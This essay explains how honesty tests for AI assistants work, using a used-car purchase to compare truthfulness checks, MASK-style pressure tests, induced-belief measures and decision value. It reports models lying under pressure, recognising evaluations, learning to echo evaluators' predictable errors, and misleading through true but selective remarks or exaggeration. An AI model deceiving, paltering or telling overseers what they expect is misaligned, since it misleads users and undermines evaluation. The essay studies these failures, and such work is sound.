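# Judging AI honesty by the decision value of what users come to believe

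## What an honesty test can measure

People act on what AI assistants tell them about symptoms, contracts and purchases, so it matters whether the assistants are honest. Researchers test this in several ways. Some tests check whether an assistant's statements are true, and others check whether it says what it believes. Still others measure what users come to believe, or how well they decide. An assistant can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, for example by misleading users with true statements or helping them with a false simplification.

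All of these tests fit somewhere along a chain from the state of the world to the assistant's belief about it, then to the assistant's statement, the belief the user forms from that statement, the user's decision, and the outcome.

Truthfulness means saying what is true, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty, in the narrow sense, means saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) also calls a system "undeluded" if it believes only true things. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs is not.

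The induced belief is the probability a user gives to a claim after hearing the assistant. Its value depends on what the user has to decide. A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a payoff for each combination of action and state. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) uses essentially this definition and adds a description of how the information people receive relates to the true state. A threshold is the probability at which the best action changes. Decision value is the expected payoff of the action a user takes based on the induced belief, judged by the true state or by the best available evidence.

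### A used car and three replies

Suppose a buyer is considering a used car. Buying is worth +$1,000 to her if the gearbox is sound and -$3,000 if it is faulty. Walking away is worth 0. She puts the chance of a fault at 0.2, while the assistant has evidence that supports 0.6. It can stay silent, or it can give one of three replies:

- Reply A: "about 60% likely to be faulty". She believes it, and her probability rises to 0.6.
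- Reply B: "it passed its last inspection". This is true, and it reassures her. Her probability falls to 0.05.
- Reply C: "the gearbox is faulty". This goes further than the evidence supports. Her probability rises to 1.

If she thinks the gearbox is faulty with probability p, her expected payoff from buying is 1,000 × (1 − p) − 3,000 × p, or 1,000 − 4,000p dollars. Walking away pays zero, so she should buy only if p is below 0.25. A faulty gearbox would cost her three times what she would gain from a sound one, so buying makes sense only if a sound gearbox is more than three times as likely as a faulty one.

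In a second version of the problem, she can first pay $200 for an inspection that shows for certain whether the gearbox is sound. She then buys only if it is, so the expected payoff of inspecting is 1,000 × (1 − p) − 200, or 800 − 1,000p. This exceeds the payoff of buying outright once p is above 200/3,000, about 0.067, and is positive until p reaches 0.8. She should buy outright if p is below about 0.067, inspect if it is between 0.067 and 0.8, and walk away if it is higher.

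| | Her probability of a fault | No inspection on offer | Inspection on offer for $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.2 | buys | inspects |
| Reply A | 0.6 | walks away | inspects |
| Reply B | 0.05 | buys | buys without inspecting |
| Reply C | 1 | walks away | walks away without inspecting |

Given the assistant's evidence, her best action is to walk away in the first version and to inspect in the second. Replies A and C both lead her to the best action in the first version, but only A does in the second. If the assistant says nothing, she makes the wrong decision in the first version but still inspects in the second, because her own doubt is reason enough. The same words can therefore help, harm or make no difference, depending on the listener's options.

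The four beliefs in the table are assumptions. Another buyer might discount an old inspection report entirely, or think a salesman who says "faulty" is overstating the problem. Any judgment about the beliefs a statement induces presupposes a listener model, which is a rule for how a given listener changes their beliefs on hearing a statement.

Which reply was the most honest? The answer depends on the link one examines.

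### Comparing the statement with the world

A truthfulness test needs only the statement and the facts. Reply B passes, and Reply C passes if the gearbox is faulty, which on the assistant's evidence happens in six out of ten such cases. Reply A is harder to check because a single gearbox can't confirm or refute a probability of 60%. A tester would have to collect many such forecasts and count how often the faults appear.

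Evans and colleagues argue for standards based on what an AI system said rather than on its effects. Showing that a statement did harm requires tracing events well beyond the statement itself, and some people never find out they were deceived. Their proposal covers reply C through its standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Under the proposal, even a claim that is more likely true than not can be unacceptable if its wording suggests far more confidence than the evidence supports. Reply B is harder to cover. They want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, and they count this as part of "broad" truthfulness. But they find the broad notion too vague to enforce, and the narrow standard they recommend does not take into account how any particular listener reacts.

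### Comparing the statement with the speaker's belief

Under narrow honesty, reply A seems clearly best, because the assistant reports the 0.6 that its evidence supports. This holds only if honesty concerns degrees of belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that names the value the agent considers most probable. If the buyer asks whether the gearbox is faulty, the most probable value is "faulty", so reply C counts as honest. The definition suits questions where a well-informed agent can be nearly certain. The paper proves that in suitable environments a sufficiently capable agent, placed so that it can guess correctly, is honest exactly when it is truthful. That result doesn't cover the car, because the evidence leaves a 40% chance that the best guess is wrong. For such uncertain questions, a definition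 based on the best guess allows overstatement.

Facts are easier to observe than beliefs, but Friedl and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about substituting truth checks for honesty checks. An agent that reports its own best guess and an agent that predicts what its evaluator would accept as true can behave identically wherever the evaluator makes no mistakes. They differ only on questions the evaluator gets wrong, and training that relies on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that it produces the first kind of agent rather than the second.

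*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure a model's belief directly. It contains 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer. The test puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press release, and separately asks it about the same proposition several times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. No model in the paper's charted results was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.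 Separating honesty from accuracy remains useful, because a more knowledgeable model can score better on a truth test without being any more honest.

MASK excludes lies of omission by design. Reply B makes no claim about the gearbox, so the benchmark would most likely classify it as evasive, which does not count as lying.

It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs to compare its statements with. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. But in a later study, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) tested whether an observer can use a single hidden quantity, read as a degree of belief, to predict a model's answers to new prompts, and found that this works for highly capable models. The result supports speaking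 of an assistant's belief, though it does not show that a model reports that belief correctly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes checking such reports by asking the model for a probability, letting it choose an action, and testing whether the action helps to predict the true state beyond what the stated probability predicts. If it does, the model's choices draw on information missing from its report. In the car example, this would mean that the assistant reports 0.6 when asked but acts as if it knew more when choosing for itself.

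### Following the effect on the listener

A test of induced belief catches reply B because it measures the effect on the buyer. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) staged conversations between language models, including one where a seller wants a buyer to come to a house showing. They measured how much further the buyer's beliefs about the features of the house were from the truth after the conversation than before it, and called this increase "belief misalignment". On 60 dialogues rated by 20 people, belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with human judgments of how deceptive the speaker was, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements. People's judgments of deception apparently track the damage to the listener's beliefs more closely than the number of falsehoods. However, the listeners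 were also language models, and another model estimated what they believed.

The measure also works best when the speaker knows the facts, as the house seller does. In the car example, the assistant does not know whether the gearbox is sound. If it happens to be, reply B moves the buyer towards the truth and reply A moves her away from it, so scoring her belief against the facts of that one car would favour B, the misleading reply. A fair score has to take account of the evidence or average over many cars.

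Further along the chain are tests of decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to list possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models and the others used whatever they normally would. The study makes it possible to see where along the chain the information got lost:

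- The models alone, with the full scenario in front of them, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.
- In conversation with participants, who often left out details, they mentioned one in roughly 66% to 73% of cases.
- The participants themselves then listed one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

Participants without an assigned model did better at naming conditions than those with one, and about equally well at choosing what to do. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and the percentages may well have improved. Still, a test of the models alone would have missed most of the loss.

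Nobody in that study was ill, so it measured decisions against the doctors' agreed answers and not against outcomes. This is arguably the better way to judge a decision. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry. The choice was right if it maximised the expected payoff given the forecast at the time. Likewise, a buyer who hears reply A and walks away has decided well even if the gearbox was sound. Hullman and colleagues also insist that participants must know the payoffs and have enough information to work out the best action. Otherwise, researchers cannot distinguish participants' mistakes from guesses about what the experimenter wanted. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in human judgment, only 10 met this condition.

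### Grice's maxims and Murphy's forecasts

The distinction between true words and useful words is much older than AI assistants. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with a few maxims. His maxim of Quality, as quoted in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), begins "Do not say what you believe to be false" and also rules out claims for which the speaker lacks adequate evidence. Reply C breaks the evidence requirement even if the gearbox is faulty. The maxim of Relation is "Be relevant". Liu and colleagues adopt a later reading, on which a remark is relevant if it improves the listener's decision. On this reading, reply B satisfies Quality but fails Relation.

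*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) combined the maxims of truthfulness and relevance in one model, in which a speaker influences the listener's beliefs to improve the listener's actions. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) later reported experiments in which human speakers gave some weight to both maxims and, when truth and usefulness conflicted, traded one off against the other by degrees.

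Meteorologists drew a similar distinction from practical experience. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three ways in which a forecast can be good. Consistency is its agreement with the forecaster's own judgment, quality is its agreement with the weather that followed, and value is its benefit to people who use it to make decisions. Consistency corresponds to narrow honesty, quality to truthfulness, and value to decision value. Murphy's "quality" differs from Grice's maxim of quality, the first half of which is closer to consistency. Consistency was the difficult one to verify, because an outsider sees the forecast and the weather but not the judgment behind the forecast. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in an evaluation of weather forecasts, stated that they could say nothing about it.

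Murphy's scheme has no separate place for the induced belief. This matters little if users take a forecast of 60% at face value, as the buyer does with reply A, but replies B and C give her no probability to adopt, so she has to form her own. Murphy does describe the relation between forecast quality and value as inherently nonlinear, meaning that better forecasts do not bring proportionate benefits. In the first version of the car problem, for example, a hint that raises the buyer's probability of a fault from 0.20 to 0.24 brings her closer to what the evidence supports, but she still buys. A further rise to 0.26 takes her past the threshold, and she decides not to buy.

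## Checking the statement

The simplest tests of an assistant check only what it said. To score a long answer, a tester splits it into claims, compares each with a reference such as a database or an expert's notes, and reports the share that is true as the assistant's statement accuracy.

Suppose the assistant tells the car buyer: "This is a 2016 model with one previous owner. It passed its last inspection in March, and the gearbox is faulty." A tester could split this into five claims: the model year, the number of owners, the inspection result, the inspection date and the state of the gearbox. If the records confirm the first four and a mechanic finds nothing wrong with the gearbox, the answer scores 4/5, or 80%. A tester who treats the inspection result and its date as one claim gets 3/4, or 75%, so scores are comparable only if everyone splits answers the same way. Each claim also counts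 equally, although the gearbox claim matters more to the buyer than the other four combined.

Finding a reference can be harder than splitting the answer. In an example from Evans and colleagues, evaluators can compare a weather forecast for a particular day next year with what is usual for the place and season. But informed people disagree about how minimum wages affect employment, so evaluators may have no probability to compare a claim with. Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident claims on such questions and allowing hedged ones. They would allow even a hedged claim that the Earth is flat if the system added that almost every scientist disagrees, because a ban on minority views could protect a mistaken consensus.

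They also distinguish a hedge from a probability. A hedge encourages the listener to look for other evidence, while a firm "exactly 72%" suggests there is little point in looking, so evaluators can fault the figure for being too high or too low. This helps evaluators check reply A, "about 60% likely to be faulty". The condition of one gearbox cannot confirm that probability, but evaluators who have the assistant's evidence can compare it with their own estimate.

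### Asking with and without pressure

Checking claims shows whether an assistant was right, but not whether it said what it believed. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present results from truthfulness benchmarks as evidence of honesty. Their MASK benchmark instead compares what a model says under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The pressure may come from instructions that privately state a fact and encourage the model to tell the user something different, or that ask it to continue a draft containing a falsehood. The model gets the neutral question three times, then two related questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no one. If its answers conflict, it is counted as having no belief on the matter. A second language model records which value of the proposition each answer commits to, counting "all scientific evidence indicates" as a commitment but not "some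 people say". A program then compares the recorded values.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdict on 86.4% of them. After GPT-4o had answered, they also removed the pressure and asked it whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. So individual verdicts are fairly unreliable, but labelling errors alone can't easily explain large differences between models.

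Among ten prominent models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. The most capable models held correct beliefs on more than 70% of the propositions, so ignorance was not the cause of many of their false statements.

The headline "honesty score" is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%. Each charted model gave openly honest answers in no more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cases must have been evasions or missing beliefs.

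### Newer scores

Scores have risen a lot since then. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top scores in October 2026 were about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 95.3% with extended thinking, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 60.1%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

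Progress has been uneven, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often follows instructions to lie when it judges the lie to be fairly harmless.

Differences between developers also remain wide. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Meta's coding model, Code World Model, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A study summarised in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also found that models of similar size and accuracy differed in honesty. Honesty under pressure seems to depend heavily on how developers train a model, and it can change without any gain in knowledge. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3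 70B from 53.6% to 81.2% by altering its internal activations as it wrote its answers.

A score of 96% doesn't necessarily mean near-perfect honesty. According to Scale Labs, evasive answers and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total, depending on the model. If they make up 30% for a model that scores 96%, that model openly stated its belief in only 66% of cases. The prompt writers also tested their prompts against models from 2024, so newer models may avoid the traps more easily.

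Models may also recognise a test, and a test of honesty under pressure is only informative if the model believes the pressure is real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts. Those audits were separate from MASK, and the figure does not show whether the awareness made the model more honest.

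It is also unclear how far the scores carry over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, and found no significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and deceiving the other players is part of the game.

### The case for rules about statements

Evans and colleagues made an early and thorough case for such rules in 2021. The rules are appealing in practice because an evaluator needs very little information to apply them. An outsider can see little of the buyer's prior belief, finances or other options, but can compare the assistant's recorded words with the evidence.

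A rule about statements is also the same for everyone, which matters because a conversational system can adapt to each user. Evans and colleagues warn that it could lie to the people who know least about a topic and tell the truth to those who know more, so that nobody who could expose the lies hears them. Under a rule about statements, the same check applies to both conversations, and a developer can't excuse a falsehood by arguing that a particular user was better off believing it.

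Because the test is public, people can enforce it. Evans and colleagues envisage certifying AI systems before use and having a body rule on complaints afterwards. The body would apply the standard against negligent falsehoods without needing to know why the system made the statement. The minimum standard could rise as the technology improves, and penalties could increase steeply with how severe the falsehood is.

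They prefer truthfulness to narrow honesty as the legal standard, partly because an honesty rule has loopholes. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that other staff know to be false. Similarly, a large AI system could produce a falsehood without any single part saying something it disbelieves. A rule against falsehoods holds the company responsible for the system as a whole. An honesty rule could even reward developers for training a system to believe a falsehood they profit from.

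A dependable minimum standard also makes an assistant's true statements more useful, because people who cannot tell its truths from its falsehoods have to discount both. The standard is achievable because a system that is unsure can say so or decline to answer.

Evans and colleagues also answer the objection that true statements can mislead. In what they call "truthfulness amplification," the user asks follow-up questions whose answers evaluators can also check. The buyer could ask whether a day of independent research would change her mind about the car, or whether an outside auditor would call the conversation misleading. An assistant that has been hiding something must then reveal it, refuse to answer, or tell a falsehood that breaks the rule. If the auditor has a public record of past verdicts, evaluators can check even the answer about whether the conversation was misleading.

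This is a strong case, particularly for law and certification, where an accused developer is entitled to know what the rule was and how it was broken. Its main weakness as an enforcement scheme is that it depends on whoever decides what is true. Evans and colleagues recognise that political interests could capture the body making those decisions, and that evaluators would need to understand important topics at least as well as the systems they judge.

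### When rewarding truth rewards honesty

Because developers usually cannot observe a model's beliefs, they can reward it for saying what is true but not directly for saying what it believes. Friedl and colleagues show when the two rewards are equivalent.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. If it believes there is a 60% chance that "faulty" is true and a 40% chance that "sound" is, answering "faulty" has an expected reward of 0.6 and answering "sound" 0.4. The agent does best by giving its own best guess, which is what Friedl and colleagues mean by an honest answer. The argument holds even if that guess is wrong. Their example is a football referee who relies on the linesmen and whose calls are all checked afterwards by an infallible video review. If each correct call earns a reward, the referee should always say what he thinks most likely, and he remains honest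 even when the linesmen have misled him.

Random mistakes by the evaluator need not change which answer has the higher expected reward. Suppose the evaluator gives the wrong verdict in a random 10% of cases. The expected reward for "faulty" is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and for "sound" it is 0.42. The best guess still has the higher expected reward at any random error rate below one half.

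Predictable mistakes are different because an agent can learn to match them. If the evaluator always assumes that a car that passed its last inspection has a sound gearbox, an agent that notices this earns more by calling all such gearboxes sound, whatever it believes. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is fully capable in their sense ends up giving the answers the evaluator believes. The agent is then dishonest wherever its own best guess differs from those answers.

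Even flawless feedback may not make a model honest if the evaluator would misjudge questions outside the training set. In one of their examples, a human engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every training label is right. The model may still learn to predict the engineer's verdict, which differs from the truth only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. Rewarding truth therefore supports honesty least where evaluators are unreliable, which is also where users most need an assistant that knows more than they do.

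Even a perfect evaluator would not prevent overstatement, because in this argument the reward goes to a definite answer. In the car example, the agent would learn to give reply C and would have no incentive to add that the chance is only 60%.

### Saying less and scoring more

All these tests start from the claims an assistant makes, so they mostly miss what it leaves out. In the five-claim answer about the car, only the claim about the gearbox was false. If the assistant drops that claim, the score rises from 80% to 100%. If it keeps the claim and adds five safe, true claims about the colour and the number of doors, the score rises to 90%. Neither change gives the buyer better information about the gearbox.

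MASK allows something similar. A model that lies in 40% of cases, is openly honest in another 40% and evades the rest gets an honesty score of 60%. If it learns to evade whenever it would have lied, its score rises to 100%. That may well be an improvement, but users still learn what the model believes in only 40% of cases.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no beliefs that never says anything trivially satisfies their definitions. They want developers to aim also for systems that would state any given truth if asked. Developers then have to choose how much to reward an answer compared with a refusal. Suppose a true answer earns 1, a false one 0, and a refusal r, somewhere in between. A model that maximises its expected reward answers only when its confidence exceeds r. At r = 0 it always guesses, and at r = 1 it answers only when it is certain. Anthropic reports such a difference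 between two of its models. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is nearly the same. Someone who would be badly hurt by a wrong answer is better served on these questions by Mythos 5, which gives fewer of them.

A tester can try to penalise omission by listing the facts a good answer should contain and counting how many appear, but which facts belong on the list depends on what the listener wants to do. The state of the gearbox is essential to someone who wants to drive the car but irrelevant to someone who wants only its seats. Using such a list therefore removes one of the check's main attractions, its independence from the listener's goals.

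Other ways of misleading are harder to list, and a claim-by-claim check can miss them because every statement may be true. An assistant can write four paragraphs about the new tyres and half a sentence about the gearbox. It can mention a passed inspection and let the buyer assume that the inspector examined the gearbox. It can answer a question about the gearbox with a true statement about the engine. Even a well-supported "about 60% likely" can mislead if one buyer takes it as little more than a coin toss and another as near-certainty.

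Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define deception as manipulating someone by inducing false beliefs. They note that there may be no clear line between fair persuasion and manipulation when a speaker selects facts to support a case. Their definition covers misleading truths (paltering), but applying it requires evidence about the listener.

Liar's Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive model outputs described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), extends statement-based testing to strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared MASK's labels, which each rest on a single proposition, with the verdicts of a language model that read the full transcript, and found low agreement. The language model often found lies in transcripts that MASK had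 labelled honest, because the tested model had lied about something other than the chosen proposition. According to the paper, this is less serious when MASK is used to compare models, since a similar bias affects them all.

The tests would give roughly these results for the car buyer's assistant. The last column assumes that the assistant consistently gives "faulty" as its best guess when asked neutrally. MASK itself avoids uncertain cases like this one.

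| | Share of claims true | Rule against negligent falsehoods | Comparison with belief, as in MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | no claims to score | passes | evasive |
| Reply A: "about 60% likely to be faulty" | one car cannot settle it | passes | probably evasive, as it commits to neither answer |
| Reply B: "it passed its last inspection" | 100% | passes | evasive |
| Reply C: "the gearbox is faulty" | 100% if faulty, 0% if sound | fails, as it is too confident | honest |

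None of the replies counts as a lie in the last column, so all four would receive full marks on the headline honesty score. The rule against negligent falsehoods does better because it separates A from C. But reply B loses no marks on any test in the table, though it is the only reply after which the buyer pays for the car without having it inspected.

Follow-up questions could still expose reply B. If the buyer asked whether the assistant had any evidence of a gearbox fault, "no" would be a plain falsehood. But she would have to think of asking, and reply B has lowered her estimate of a fault from 20% to 5%.

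## How a statement becomes a belief

The drop in the buyer's estimate from 20% to 5% after reply B, "it passed its last inspection", depended on an assumed model of how a listener turns a statement into a belief. Every test of induced belief uses such a model, even if its designers never write it down.

We can compare listeners using a smaller version of the car problem. Suppose the assistant knows whether the gearbox is faulty, says only true things, and can make one of two remarks. "It passed its last inspection" is true either way, because the inspector did not look at the gearbox. "The gearbox is faulty" is true only if there is a fault. The buyer knows all this and puts the chance of a fault at 0.2. As before, she should pay $200 for her own inspection if she thinks the probability of a fault is between about 0.067 and 0.8, and buy outright if it is lower. The assistant says "it passed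 its last inspection".

### Taking the words literally

A literal listener rules out the states that the words exclude and changes nothing else:

P(state | words) ∝ truth(words, state) × P(state)

Here truth(words, state) is 1 if the words are true in that state and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The remark is true with or without a fault, so the buyer's probability stays at 0.2. She pays for an inspection, as she would have if the assistant had said nothing.

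Liu and colleagues built this listener into their measure of helpfulness. It rules out the states that contradict the statement, works out the expected payoff of each action, and tends to choose those with higher payoffs. The statement's score is the true payoff of those choices. This suits their signalling-bandit task, in which each statement gives a feature a value, such as "Spots are +1", and implies little else. The same measure would give the remark in reply B the same score as silence. A test with a literal listener can detect the harm done by false statements, but not by true statements chosen for what they suggest.

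### Asking why the speaker chose these words

The Rational Speech Act framework models a listener who also considers what the speaker could have said instead. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe it in three layers. The first is the literal listener. The second is a speaker who tends to choose the words that would best lead a literal listener to the truth. The third is the pragmatic listener, who works out in which state such a speaker would most likely have used these words. If longer phrases cost the speaker nothing extra, the rules are:

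Speaker: P(words | state) ∝ P_literal(state | words)^α

Pragmatic listener: P(state | words) ∝ P(words | state) × P(state)

The number α controls how reliably the speaker picks the most informative words. With α = 1, the buyer reasons as follows:

- If the gearbox is faulty, saying so would raise a literal listener's probability of the truth to 1, while the inspection remark would leave it at 0.2. The speaker therefore makes the inspection remark with probability 0.2/1.2, or one in six.
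- If the gearbox is sound, the inspection remark is the only true one, so the speaker always makes it.
- The weight on "faulty" is 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.033 and the weight on "sound" is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The probability of a fault is 0.033/0.833 = 0.04.

She thinks the assistant would probably have mentioned a fault. At 0.04 she buys without an inspection, so the remark that had no effect on the literal listener changes her decision. The 5% assumed earlier is roughly what a pragmatic listener would believe.

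The result depends on modelling details. With α = 2, the buyer's probability falls to about 0.01. Scontras and colleagues usually have the literal listener start with equal probabilities for all states. If the speaker imagines such a listener, the buyer's probability ends up at 0.077, just high enough for her to pay for the inspection. The choice between two standard versions of the model can therefore determine whether a test counts the remark as harmful.

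It is also uncertain how often people reason this way. In a typical experiment, participants see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker says "blue". A literal listener splits the probability evenly between the two blue objects. A pragmatic listener gives the blue square 60%, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". Frank and Goodman, who introduced the model in 2012, reported a correlation of 0.99 between its predictions and people's answers. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, pointed out that such reasoning could identify the target in only about 17% of the items. In most of the others, either the word alone identified the target or no reasoning could. In their own three experiments, the pragmatic model fitted people's answers no better than a model of a literal listener who also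 took into account which objects stood out.

Each of these games consists of a single word and a single choice, which gives people little reason to think about the speaker. The results are a reason not to assume that listeners are pragmatic in sparse, artificial tasks. They are weaker evidence about how a buyer who asked about a gearbox would interpret an answer about an inspection.

A tester who does not want to choose between the two models can vary how deeply the listener reasons. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes a "Bounded Pragmatic Listener" that reasons to a depth of 0, 1 or 2 and represents prior probabilities and the speaker's behaviour with limited accuracy. If a remark is harmless at one depth and misleading at another, that difference is worth reporting.

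### Allowing for the speaker's motives

The pragmatic listener above assumes that the speaker wants her to know the truth. A sales assistant may want her to buy. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, add this motive to the value that the speaker places on each possible remark:

Value of the words = ln P_literal(true state | words) + β × ln P_literal(desired state | words)

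β measures how strongly the speaker wants the listener to believe in the desired state, and when β = 0 the speaker is the cooperative speaker. In the car example, the desired state is a sound gearbox. "The gearbox is faulty" would reduce a literal listener's probability of that state to 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the assistant never says it for any β above 0. It makes the inspection remark whether or not there is a fault, and a buyer who knows this stays at 0.2.

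When a listener corrects for a speaker's motive, her belief can also move in the opposite direction from the one the speaker intended. Suppose there is a third possible remark, "the gearbox passed its own test", which is true only if the gearbox is sound. An eager seller would prefer it. With β = 2, the seller of a sound car makes the weaker inspection remark only about 34% of the time, while the seller of a faulty car has no better remark available. Hearing the inspection remark therefore raises the buyer's probability of a fault to about 0.42. If she took the assistant to be cooperative, the same remark would lower it to about 0.09.

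Barnett and colleagues tested this "weak evidence effect" on 723 people with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge decides whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is above five inches. One contestant earns a reward if the judge says "longer", the other if the judge says "shorter", and each may show the judge one stick. A six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer" is weak evidence in that contestant's favour.

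Before judging, participants said which stick they expected each contestant to show. About 67% expected the strongest one. After seeing weak evidence, this group moved away from the contestant's side, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 33% took the evidence roughly at face value and averaged 50.1. The same true evidence therefore moved the two groups differently. Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A test of an assistant should at least ask users what they think the assistant is trying to achieve, because an average over users with different expectations could hide the effect on each group.

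A trusting listener makes no correction. She reasons as if β were 0, whoever is speaking. In the original version with two remarks, the four listeners compare as follows:

| Listener | What she assumes about the assistant | Probability of a fault | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | its words are true | 0.20 | inspects |
| Pragmatic, with a cooperative assistant | it wants to inform her | 0.04 | buys without inspecting |
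| Correcting, with a selling assistant | it wants her to buy | 0.20 | inspects |
| Trusting, with a selling assistant | it wants to inform her | 0.04 | buys without inspecting |

The pragmatic and trusting listeners do the same calculation. Their answer of 0.04 is right if the assistant is cooperative, because a cooperative assistant usually mentions a fault, but it is five times too low if the assistant is selling. Whether the remark misleads the listener therefore depends on how accurately she judges the speaker.

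### A benchmark with a known exaggeration

If listeners know how much a speaker exaggerates, they can correct for it more easily than for selection. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) measured exaggeration with the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of "cheap talk", which means messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot verify.

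A sender sees a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks an action between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to exceed the state by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action and their ideal action.

If the receiver believed every number, the sender would overstate. A receiver who expected this would discount the number, which would give the sender a reason to overstate further. Crawford and Sobel showed that informative communication can be stable only if the sender names a range containing the state. If the sender's bias is b, the maximum number of ranges is the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven ranges. A bias of 0.12 allows only two, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver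 responds with the midpoint of the named range, 0.13 or 0.63. When the state is exactly 0.26, the sender's ideal action is 0.38, which is halfway between the two responses, so the sender has no reason to prefer either message.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role and collected 39,569 messages. Unless the researchers suggested using ranges, the models typically announced the state plus the bias, so with a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, the message would be "0.62". Telling a model to maximise its own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. On a scale from 0 for uninformative messages to 1 for full revelation, the models scored between 0.82 and 0.96 depending on the bias, while the theory predicts 0.18 to 0.53. These figures exclude one model that too often ignored the required format.

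A receiver who knows that the sender adds 0.12 can subtract it and recover the state exactly, so the sender gains nothing from exaggerating. A trusting receiver acts on 0.62, as the sender wanted. Similarly, suppose a sales assistant always subtracts 40 percentage points from its estimate of the chance that a car has a fault, and tells the buyer "about 5%" when its evidence supports 45%. If she knows about the habit, she pays for an inspection, and otherwise she buys the car without one.

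If a checker reads "0.62" as a claim about the state, it is false, while "between 0.26 and 1" is true. But with a bias of 0.12, even a receiver who takes the exaggerated numbers at face value has an average squared error of at most 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 for a receiver who gets only the truthful ranges. A test of statement accuracy and a test of induced belief would therefore rank the two senders in opposite orders.

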